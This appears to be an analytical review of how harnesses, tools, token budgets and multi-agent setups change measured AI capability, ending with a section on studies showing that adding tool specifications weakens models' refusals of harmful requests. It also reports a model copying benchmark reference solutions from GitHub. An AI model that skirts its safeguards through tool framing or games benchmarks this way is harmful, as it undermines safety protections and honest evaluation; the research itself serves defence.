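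Changing what the harness keeps between steps greatly affected performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the model has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. The adapter run also cost less, at $19,000 instead of $26,000. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with an adapter.

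The same change of harness can also raise one model's score and lower another's. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 98 scientific research tasks in both Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 14.1 points higher in Claude Code than in Codex and Kimi K3 scored 6.6 points higher, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 15.5 points lower and Seed2.1 Pro 5.6 points lower. These differences average almost zero, so an evaluator who reported only the average would have missed the effect on each model.

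### Experiments with small effects

In February 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested whether its general-purpose harnesses were limiting models' performance. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes about half the time. METR compared the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and of GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a METR harness that generates several possible actions and rates them before choosing one. Claude Code gave a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of resamples of the data, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%.

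METR checked several ways the test might have been unfair. It corrected a scoring fault that had rejected right answers over stray spaces and line breaks. It also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, and the time horizon barely changed. Claude Code and Codex were still at some disadvantage because they mostly serve people who check in as the agent works, and GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help when there was no user to respond. The results rule out an obvious advantage for the commercial harnesses on METR's tasks, but the test could have missed a moderate difference.

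*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the original benchmark's 731 tasks and ran three open models on the remaining 642, using three harnesses. The mini-swe-agent harness gives the model only a command line, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
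| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Only Inkling's score depended much on the harness. Scores this close to 100% leave little room for improvement, but the 51 hardest tasks show a similar pattern. GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 of them in every harness and Kimi K3 solved 41 to 45, while Inkling solved 21 to 32. Kimi K3's token use changed more than its accuracy, with 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent.

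Two smaller comparisons also found similar scores across harnesses but large differences in token use or running time. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40, but each model's success rates stayed within 8 percentage points. Eight points is only four tasks out of 50, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Outside coding, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026), in *BankerToolBench*, tested 100 investment-banking assignments in three harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 52.9 and 53.2, and GPT-5.2 between 54.5 and 56.7. GPT-5.2 took about 16 minutes per task in OpenCode and almost 30 in OpenHands.

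Harnesses also change often. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, counted between 10 and 18 releases a week for four of the five coding harnesses they studied. Many users receive these updates automatically. The researchers also ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding harness, each with the same Qwen model on 50 software repairs. The success rate ranged from 23% to 39% with no significant upward trend, and one of the earliest releases scored highest. Token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest.

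Some of that 16-point range is due to chance. The two runs of each task gave different results 12.3% of the time, which implies a standard error of about 2.5 points for each release. With that error, the scores of 35 equally good releases would span roughly 10 points. The remaining variation suggests that some updates altered capability, although they did not produce steady progress. The model was also fairly small, and the developers may have been working on features that this benchmark does not measure.

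### Why the results conflict

Some of the conflict comes from the choice of denominator. Dan and colleagues attribute 0.3% of the variance to the harness, a figure that seems incompatible with a ratio of 7.8. But they divide by the variance of single pass-or-fail outcomes. The task accounts for 32% of that and unexplained variation between runs for 65%, leaving even the model with only 2.7%. A fairer comparison uses the same ratio of average variances for every experiment, worked out from the published scores:

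| Experiment | Largest change from harness | Largest change from model | Harness variance ÷ model variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* | 13.0 points | 5.0 points | 7.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 15.5 points | 25.3 points | 0.53 |
| Dan and colleagues | 7.5 points | 12.5 points | 0.22 |
| Lau and colleagues | 2.2 points | 3.8 points | 0.21 |

The conflict narrows but does not disappear. Dan and colleagues' ratio also depends on which models are included, rising from 0.22 to about 0.8 without Inkling, the weakest model. The two remaining models are comparable, as the thesis requires, but their scores differ so little that much of this ratio is probably noise.

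Weak baselines account for another part. Leaving the minimal harness out of the experiment behind the thesis lowers the ratio from 7.8 to about 3.3. METR's baseline was stronger, since preliminary tests had suggested that it was already using the better of its two harnesses for each model. But a simple harness is not necessarily weak. mini-swe-agent, which uses only a command line, performed about as well as more elaborate harnesses for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

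A harness lowers capability much more when it discards something the model needs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the official harness, which dropped its reasoning after every action. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the model scored 38.3% when OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarised old context. ARC Prize uses a standard setup to compare models from different companies on equal terms. This is a reasonable way to rank them, but it can greatly underestimate how well a model would perform in a customer's product.

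Some harness comparisons also change the tools. In Starace's experiment, the ReAct harness had a web browser where the two structured harnesses had a search tool, and it lacked their text editor. The 28-point gap for Opus 4.7 therefore combines the effects of the loop and the tools. Opus 4.7 performed about equally well in the two structured harnesses, which had identical tools. Even with identical tools, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 86.0% of the harder questions correctly with the planner-then-executor harness and 75.2% with the three-role one.

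Internet access is an especially important difference between harnesses on older coding benchmarks, because the published fix may be online. While preparing the new version of SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. When they blocked the site, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks. If SEAL and Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 different access to the web, some of its 9.5-point gain may have come from finding answers online.

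Technical faults can also look like harness effects. An error in Anthropic's interface interrupted many of Starace's runs, mostly in the two structured harnesses. The 28-point gap excludes those runs, and counting them as failures cuts it to 14 points. Similar faults may have caused the large, opposite effects in SciWorkBench, where each harness had to work with models from other companies. Zhang and colleagues don't isolate the cause.

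Tuning a harness for particular tasks can produce the largest gains, but they can also be the least useful because they may not carry over to other tasks. With a harness hand-built for one ARC-AGI-3 environment, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% there and 0% in an unfamiliar environment, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The specialist harnesses on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard are less extreme, but Gundlach and colleagues warn that some may also fit their benchmarks too closely. Retaining a model's reasoning is a more general change, because an operator could use the same setting for any task.

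Developers may also train a model in their own harness, so that the two work well together. Gundlach and colleagues suggest this may be why Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. Opus 4.5's gain on SWE-bench Pro fits this explanation, but its tie on METR's tasks does not. Training by the harness's developer cannot explain the effects in SciWorkBench, because none of the four models came from Anthropic or OpenAI, though the models' own developers could have trained them in one of the two harnesses.

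The thesis is therefore too broad as a rule about comparable models on long tasks. Strong coding models' scores usually changed by only a few points between mature harnesses with similar tools. Larger changes are likely when one harness loses information, cannot recover from errors, or is poorly matched to a particular model. An operator cannot predict a poor match from the quality of the harness alone, so an untested pairing could perform much better or worse than expected.

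### Effects on model rankings

A harness can change which model comes first even if its average effect is small. Of the four models that Zhang and colleagues tested in both Claude Code and Codex, GLM-5.3-Flash was second in Claude Code, less than half a point behind Kimi K3, but last in Codex. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Gundlach and colleagues found that rankings changed substantially between harnesses on most benchmarks, though not on SciCode, a test of scientific programming.

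When a change of harness reverses the ranking of two models, it is weaker evidence of a large effect if the models were closely matched. In the experiment behind the thesis, the ranking of two models reversed between two harnesses in six of nine comparisons. In three of those six, the lead under one of the harnesses was half a point, or one success in 200 attempts. The paper also cites WarpGrep, a search assistant that raised scores on SWE-bench Pro by 2.1 to 2.2 points and, with MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, moved one of the two models past the other. If both models received the assistant, their scores must have been within 0.1 points of each other beforehand, because their gains differed by at most that much.

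*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* recommends publishing each score with a "harness card" that lists the tools, context rules, retries, checks, limits and permissions used. Evaluators who want to compare models should either use one harness throughout or test every model in several. Gundlach and colleagues would choose the harness based on the purpose of the test. They would use a product's own harness to predict performance in that product, and try several harnesses and keep the best result to estimate a model's maximum capability.

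### Whether the gap shrinks as models improve

A good harness can make up for skills that a model lacks, and the benefit should shrink as models acquire those skills. In the clearest example, Wang and Huang (2026, *Mingbird*) tested a model with about two billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop. It scored 0.821 out of 1 in their harness, Mingbird, and 0.271 in the best of three others. In the other harnesses, the model usually failed because it stopped too early. Of 54 runs, 53 ended within two minutes, although the time limit was at least 90 minutes. Disabling five of Mingbird's six completion checks lowered the score by 0.152 on 18 tasks that were not used in the design. These checks had shown no clear effect in Wang and Huang's other study. Wang and Huang built the harness they tested, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

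Larger models depend less on this help. Inkling, the weakest of Dan and colleagues' three models, depended most on the harness. Starace found that on the easier GAIA questions, the gap between the best and worst harness fell from 25 points for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, excluding runs interrupted by the software fault.

On the harder questions, however, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, which contradicts Starace's prediction that stronger models would be less sensitive to the harness. This result is limited as evidence about current products because the unequal tools affect these gaps too, and Starace turned off extended reasoning for every model. A harness that makes a model write a plan may help less when the model already reasons at length before acting.

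A stronger model can also lose more in a bad harness. GPT-6 Astra's hidden reasoning is useful only if the harness preserves it, and its two ARC-AGI-3 scores differed by 37 points. For the older GPT-5.6 Sol, a similar change made a difference of about 30 points. Better models may therefore need less supervision from the harness but rely more on it to preserve their work. This reliance can be hard to see near the top of a benchmark's scale, where two harnesses may both score close to 100% even if one would fail sooner on harder tasks.

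### Automated harness search

Improving a harness has mostly been manual work. Engineers at LangChain, which makes software for building agents, raised a model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, from 52.8% to 66.5% by changing only the harness. They changed the prompt, added checks and altered the code between the model and its tools. The resulting harness did less well with a different model.

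Search programs now automate changes to the harness. The program proposes a change, runs the new version on a set of tasks, and uses the results to choose the next change, while the model's weights stay fixed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* describes several such systems. One, Agentic Harness Engineering, raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%, and its improvements carried over to other model families. Another, Meta-Harness, reached 76.4% on the same benchmark.

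The best score in any such search tends to overstate the harness's true performance, as happened when Liu picked the best subset of components from a single run. The 35 Qwen Code releases show roughly how large this error can be. Their average score was 30.5%, and the best scored 39%. With a standard error of 2.5 points, the best of 35 equally good harnesses would be expected to score about 5 points above the average by luck alone. The search can also overfit its practice tasks, as happened with the hand-built ARC-AGI-3 harness. Fresh tasks and repeated runs expose both problems.

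Even with these corrections, automated search can make a model more capable than its developer's tests at release showed. Customers and attackers can run a search without access to the weights, because it only requires running the model and scoring the results. A good harness may also be worth stealing. Gundlach and colleagues note that the code for Claude Code's harness leaked by accident in March 2026. If a harness works well with many models, a leak could make all of them more capable at once. If it suits only one, a thief would also need access to that model to get the full benefit.

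## Which tools and resources add new abilities

A better harness mostly helps a model finish work it could already attempt, but a new tool can also give it new abilities. Schiestle and Imbrie note that added components can improve a model's results on existing tasks and enable entirely new ones. This difference matters when evaluators interpret a low score. If a system completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, they can expect a better tool to raise that rate. A score of zero is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill or may only lack a tool.

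### Improving and enabling

A tool enables a new ability if the model could never do the task without it, no matter how much text the model wrote before answering. If the model would sometimes succeed without the tool when given unlimited text, the tool improves an existing ability.

- A calculator improves an ability, since a model can do long multiplication in writing.
- Live search enables one. No amount of reasoning reveals today's fare to Barcelona, so without search the travel assistant can only guess.
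- A command line can do both. It performs exact calculations, but it can also read files that were never in the context, and change them.
- A laboratory interface enables a system to make physical samples and measure them. A model can predict whether a protein will stick to its target, but only an experiment can settle the question.

In practice, a large enough improvement is hard to distinguish from a new ability. Suppose a calculation takes 10,000 steps and the model gets each step right 99.9% of the time. It will finish without a mistake in about one attempt in 22,000 (0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045). Adding a program that does the calculation exactly makes success routine, even though the model could already attempt the task without it. A claim that a system "cannot" do something therefore needs to include how many attempts it had and how long each could run.

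### Search and retrieval

Search and retrieval supply facts that are missing from the weights, either from the web or from a private collection of documents. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge, is one of the few tests for which developers regularly publish scores with and without tools. R&D World (2026) collected these from Anthropic's system cards and OpenAI's launch materials:

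| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 points |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 points |

The models that know more gain less from tools, partly because they have fewer errors left to correct. Tools removed 18% of GPT-5.5's errors and 13% of Mythos 5's, a smaller difference than the raw gains suggest. Mythos 5 beat Mythos Preview by 2.2 points without tools but did not beat it with them, possibly because Mythos 5 had learned some of the facts that Mythos Preview could look up.

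These gains did not come from search alone. According to a web page on the test, *Humanity's Last Exam*, the tools for Mythos Preview included web search, page retrieval and code execution. The harness also compressed the context every 50,000 tokens, so a run could continue for up to 3 million tokens. To stop Mythos Preview from finding the test's answers online, Anthropic blocked sources known to discuss the questions. It also had another model review every transcript, and an answer was marked wrong if Mythos Preview had retrieved it from such a source.

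### Running code

Code execution replaces error-prone written arithmetic with exact computation. *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 95% without tools and 100% with code execution on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students. This is a gain of one or two problems out of 30. GPT-5.2 scored 100% without tools, so a better model could make up for the missing tool.

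A better model can't always replace a tool for running code when the task is to find out how real software behaves. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) contains 124 questions about large codebases, and answering many of them requires running the program. One question was why an email service sometimes sent replies to the wrong user. GPT-5.4 started a database, created two contacts with the same reply address, sent four test replies and recorded where each one went. Gemini 3.1 Pro only read the code and never reproduced the fault.

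Both models could run code, so having a tool is not enough. When the researchers classified the grading criteria that Claude models failed, they found that 46% of the failures came from explaining the code without evidence from running it. The best models generally ran code more often, but a weaker model might not catch up by doing so, because the stronger models may also choose better experiments.

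### Checkers that return a verdict

A checker is a tool that tests an answer and reports whether it passes. Examples include a program's test suite and Lean, the proof language. Checkers make repeated attempts worthwhile. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 2% chance of answering correctly on each attempt, 100 independent attempts have an 87% chance of including at least one right answer. This figure is optimistic, because real attempts by one model tend to share mistakes. A perfect checker would pick out a right answer whenever there was one. Without a checker, the system has to choose among the 100 answers, and a random choice is still right only 2% of the time. A majority vote helps only if the right answer is the most common one.

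*More compute, more capability*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested models with increasing token budgets. Scores kept rising in programming, cybersecurity and mathematics, where an agent can often check its work. On HealthBench, a healthcare test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that the feedback agents get from checking their work explains the difference, although health questions also differ from programming tasks in other ways. A direct experiment would give agents the same programming tasks with and without the ability to run tests.

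Most checkers also make mistakes. If the checker in the example wrongly accepted 1% of bad answers, about a third of the answers it accepted would be wrong, because right answers are rare. In *SWE Atlas*, when agents reorganised existing code, every model would have passed 60–80% of the tasks if automated tests had been the only requirement. Stricter criteria, such as whether the agent had removed the old code, lowered the pass rates by roughly 15 to 40 percentage points. More attempts would produce more code that passes the tests, but much of it could still be unfinished.

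Lean is close to a perfect checker, with one gap. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the question mathematicians asked.

### Specialised scientific models

A tool can itself be a trained model. Designing a protein usually involves several, because a designer needs a three-dimensional shape, a sequence of amino acids that will fold into it, and a way to choose which candidates to make. In November 2026, OpenAI tested whether its general-purpose models could do this work themselves, using only reasoning and basic coding tools. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) and a Japanese report, HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功*, give results for OpenAI's latest internal model on three computational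 tests:

| Task | OpenAI's internal model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Building proteins around a given feature, 30 challenges | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Folding, 200 challenges | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predicting a whole structure, average match from 0 to 1 | 0.38 | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

A specialised shape generator may therefore add little to the newest model, but a structure predictor would still add a lot. The general models are improving at structure prediction (GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, GPT-6.2 scored 0.26 and the internal model scored 0.38), but they remain far behind specialised predictors.

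OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 small proteins from GPT-6.2's designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound to their targets. GPT-6.2 produced only the shapes. A specialised model, SolubleMPNN, proposed the sequences, and others helped select the candidates. The 10.9% is therefore the success rate of a combined system. OpenAI acknowledges that the original RFdiffusion study reported higher success rates, but notes that these depend on how strictly researchers filter the designs and how they define binding.

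A second experiment tested the sequence step without a specialised sequence model. GPT-6.2 wrote new sequences for small proteins whose shapes were already available, and 123 of 296 (42%) bound. This rate is much higher than 10.9%, but the task was easier because the shapes already fitted their targets. Neither experiment ran the same design task with and without SolubleMPNN, so they don't show how much it contributed.

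UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*, which summarises a report in Nature, says some scientists suspect that the models partly reproduce proteins from their training data, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Of the 123 successful sequences, 38 matched the original protein at only 30–50% of positions. This is evidence against simple copying, but it doesn't rule out that the model had learned from related proteins. Joy Jiao, OpenAI's head of life-sciences research, accepts that key stages still need specialised systems.

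Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 protein-design tools. The model chose binding sites, ran the tools and fixed errors without human help, and it produced strong drug candidates for nine of 14 targets, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. In Anthropic's comparison, the model matched or beat experienced human operators. This shows how well the model uses the tools, but Anthropic would also have needed to run Mythos 5 without them to measure what they add.

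### Memory across sessions

Memory lets a system use facts that developers could not have put in the weights, such as a traveller's preference for aisle seats. Without it, the assistant has to ask again or guess. Memory therefore adds a new ability by the test above, but most benchmarks can't measure this because they start each task with no memory of earlier ones.

Published evidence on memory across sessions is limited. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5 gets better results by taking notes, but The Decoder points out that the company gave no benchmark. The evidence is stronger for memory within a single task, where preserving GPT-6 Astra's hidden reasoning and compressing its history raised its ARC-AGI-3 score by 37 points. To test memory across sessions, an evaluator could give one model a series of related jobs, erase its notes after each job in half of the runs, and compare performance on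 the later jobs.

### Larger token budgets

A larger token budget gives the model room to explore, check its work and recover from mistakes. When AISI raised the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on two sets of software tasks improved by about 25%. A limit of up to 5 million improved performance on Humanity's Last Exam by about 22%. The "with tools" setup for Mythos Preview allowed runs of up to 3 million tokens, so some of its apparent gain from tools may have come from the larger budget.

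Models always fail some tasks when their token budget is too small. AISI found that agents solved about 8% of its short cybersecurity tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. A longer exercise, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those rates, 30 million tokens would cost between $240 and $1,200, which a small company could easily afford.

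Across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, the fewest tokens that any agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and an evaluator can easily mistake a lack of tokens for a lack of skill. AISI estimated that with 2.5 million tokens, the strongest models complete cybersecurity tasks of about two hours 80% of the time. With 50 million tokens, it estimated the same success rate on 14-hour tasks.

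Newer models also make better use of a large token budget than older ones, so a limit that was adequate for last year's model may hide more of this year's ability. For models released over the past year, AISI's estimate of the rate of progress was about 60% higher with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. AISI had used the lower limit because, without it, models succeeded too often for the test to measure how long a task they could handle.

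### Many copies in parallel

Several copies of a model working together can divide the work, try different approaches at once and save time. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, R&D World lists Mythos 5 at 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as several agents, and Opus 4.8 at 84.3% and 88.5%. The teams made 44% fewer errors than the single agent for Mythos 5 and 27% fewer for Opus 4.8. If the teams also used more tokens in total, part of the gain would come from the larger budget. Separating the effect of teamwork from that of the budget would require giving one agent the whole team's budget.

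The largest published example is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of about 10,000 agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the web and exchange messages. About 88 hours after the first agents started, the group had proved that infinite speeds can occur. A single agent working at the same pace would have needed about a century. The effort used roughly 130 billion output tokens, or about 13 million per agent if the group produced them all. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computation cost several million dollars.

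The scale made the result possible within a week, but OpenAI's account doesn't show how many agents the proof required. OpenAI reported no run with one agent, or with a hundred, on the same problem. The number of agents was also one of several causes. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours, and OpenAI gave that solution to the Navier–Stokes agents. OpenAI also moved useful ideas between groups and switched to a further trained version of the model during the work, which changed the weights. The approach relied heavily on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed.

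Hindustan Times reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself for eight days and built a working prototype operating system from an empty folder. A run with fewer copies would show whether the large team made the project possible or only made it faster.

### Cyber and biology evaluations

The clearest published results on dangerous abilities come from changing the token budget, not the tools. AISI ran seven models on two simulated cyberattacks, one with 32 steps and one with seven. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. Raising it required no special skill from the person running the model. Better models made a larger difference. At a fixed 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed in the 32-step exercise rose from 1.7 with the August 2024 version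 of GPT-4o to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

Biology evaluations more often test a model together with its tools, which makes their contributions hard to separate. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on two difficult scenarios. Of 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within the allowed 16 hours without the model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams also had serious operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to the product and its tools and not necessarily to the model. Teams might therefore have written better reports with the same model and a smoother product, so the low feasibility scores are not a firm upper limit on what the model can contribute.

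### Tools that the model writes

Removing the travel assistant's time-zone calculator changes little if the assistant still has a command line, because the model can write a replacement in a few lines. Recent models can also replace much more complex tools. GPT-6.2 wrote the code that generated its protein shapes, a job scientists usually give to a specialised model. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that the model excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, with only high-level human input, trained a model that was 100 times smaller than one recently published in the journal Science and outperformed it.

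Models can also devise new methods. According to Hindustan Times, Mythos 5.2 found a new way to predict the structure of capsids, protein shells that can carry gene therapies, and accurately modelled 28 of the 34 it attempted.

Once a system has a command line, a list of its installed tools is therefore a poor guide to which computations it can perform. Time, processing power, data and access to the outside world limit it more. The travel assistant can write its own calculator, but it needs a network connection to get live fares and a payment credential to make a purchase. A lack of data can be just as restrictive. In OpenAI's tests, the models had coding tools but no internet access or specialised models, and they were far worse than ESMFold2 at predicting whole structures.

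Writing a tool also uses tokens up front, so its value depends on the token limit and on whether the system can save the tool between sessions. Suppose a model uses 2 million tokens to write a program that saves 100,000 tokens each time it runs. After 20 runs, the program has saved as many tokens as it took to write. A test with a limit of 1 million tokens would never reveal this ability, and a system without memory would have to rebuild the program in every session. If the harness saves the program, the system gains a component that its developer has never tested.

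Evaluators can account for this by testing three configurations: the model without tools, the model with a command line, and the model with both a command line and the specialised tool. Comparing the last two shows what the specialised tool adds for a model that can program. If a developer's argument for safety depends on withholding that tool, the second configuration needs the most thorough testing, with a budget large enough for the model to try to build a substitute.

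## Whether refusals survive when tools are added

Adding tools to a model can change how it tends to behave as well as what it can do. For example, it may refuse fewer harmful requests than it did in a chat. Most safety tests still measure refusals in written answers, so their results may not apply when the same model works as an agent.

Studies usually measure the refusal rate, but a low refusal rate does not necessarily mean a high harm rate. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), DrugAgent, a harness for drug research, refused only 8.7% of harmful requests on average, yet it successfully gave a harmful answer just 1.3% of the time. In the remaining cases, it neither refused nor succeeded. When refusals fall, a system therefore attempts more harmful tasks, but how many it completes depends on its capability.

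### The effect of tool specifications

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, gave a small open model, Llama 3.1-8B, the same harmful requests in two forms. The chat form contained only the model's default instructions and the request. The agent form added a description of the agent's role, instructions for using tools, and the tool specifications. The model refused 58% of the requests in the chat form and 3% in the agent form.

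To find out which addition mattered, the researchers examined the internal activity of three small open models. They took 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 turn each into a harmless one with as few changes as possible. Subtracting a model's average activity on the harmless requests from its average on the harmful ones gives a "refusal direction", r. If h is the model's internal state after it has read a new request, the refusal score is

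s = h · r / |r|.

The researchers calculated r from 70% of the pairs, in chat form, and used it to score the rest.

They then measured how well the scores separated harmful requests from harmless ones, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

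| Input | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Chat + role description | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Chat + role + tool instructions | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Full agent input, with tool specifications | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Chat padded to the length of the agent input | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Agent input, specifications in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
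| Agent input, specifications in invented words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

Pan and colleagues attribute an average fall of 0.136 to the tool specifications, but that figure compares the full agent input with a bare chat, so it also includes the effect of the tool instructions. The specifications alone account for about 0.10, which is still the largest single drop for every model. The longer input explains little of the fall, because padding the chat with harmless text had a much smaller effect.

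The last two rows compare the effects of a specification's format and its meaning. Developers usually write specifications as schemas, with nested brackets, field names and data types. Much of the separation returned when the researchers rewrote the schemas as plain text with the same meaning, but little changed when they kept the schemas and replaced the words with invented ones. The format therefore reduced the separation more than the information about what the tools could do did, possibly because models learn in training to respond to a schema by calling a tool.

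The researchers also tested whether the change affected behaviour, since an AUROC describes only internal activity. They calculated the average shift that the schema format produced in Llama's activity and subtracted it while the model was writing. Refusals rose from 5% to 47.5%, and harmful tool calls fell from 95% to 45%. Doubling the strength of the edit made 77.5% of the outputs unusable. This is good evidence that the format contributes to unsafe calls in this model, but the edit is too blunt to serve as a safeguard.

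### Explanations for the drop

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in eight open models with 8 to 70 billion weights. A system prompt that encouraged tool use had no consistent effect when no tools were present. Adding the tools lowered refusals in all eight models, even when the prompt told the model to reply in ordinary conversation. An instruction to call a tool lowered them further. Between plain chat and full tool use, the refusal rate fell from 94% to 10% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 89% to 61% for Llama-3.1-70B, and from 94% to 78% for Gemma-4-12B.

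The exact size of the first drop is uncertain because the scoring changed at the same point. A judge model classified the replies in the conditions without tools, while a program checked for particular tool calls in the conditions with tools. This change doesn't affect the further drop after the instruction to call a tool.

The two studies explain the drop differently, but their accounts are partly compatible. Pan and colleagues conclude that schemas weaken the model's refusal signal. Rodríguez and colleagues could still read from a model's internal activity whether a request was harmful, but it took a much stronger harm signal to make the model refuse than in a chat. On agent inputs, Llama's AUROC was 0.740 with a direction learned from chats and 0.834 with one learned from agent inputs, so much of the information was still present in a different form.

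A weakened refusal signal doesn't explain every unsafe tool call. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that the signal weakened in four of five models. Restoring it reversed only a minority of unsafe calls in four of the five models. When a call was reversed, the model usually made no call rather than a safer one.

Training a model to refuse in writing may not stop it from calling tools for harmful requests. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that some open models wrote a refusal but still called the search tool. Further training on written refusals reduced harmful calls in some models while preserving 94.9–99.0% of their harmless calls. After the same training, Qwen2.5-7B produced repetitive output, and Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling tools for harmless requests.

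### Judging the request in plain text

Pan and colleagues used their finding about format to build a safeguard called SafeKeep. It first gives the model the request and the tool specifications in plain text and prompts it to classify the request as safe or unsafe to carry out. If the request is classified as safe, SafeKeep sends it to the ordinary agent with the original schemas. Otherwise, SafeKeep blocks the tools and starts the model's reply with a short refusal, which the model then completes. Operators can use SafeKeep with proprietary models because it needs no access to the weights.

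On AgentHarm, a set of 176 harmful agent tasks and 176 similar harmless ones, SafeKeep raised the average refusal rate across four models from 23.8% to 70.6%. A version that asked the same question but kept the schemas reached only 45.0%, so the extra check accounts for part of the gain and the plain text for the rest. In a separate test of prompt injection, SafeKeep reduced the average success rate of attacks from 25.6% to 2.5%.

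The published scores also imply that SafeKeep made agents mishandle more harmless tasks. Average accuracy on all the AgentHarm tasks rose from 60.9% to 79.6%, but that average covers equal numbers of harmful and harmless tasks. Working backwards from it suggests that agents handled about 89% of the harmless tasks correctly with SafeKeep, down from about 98% without it.

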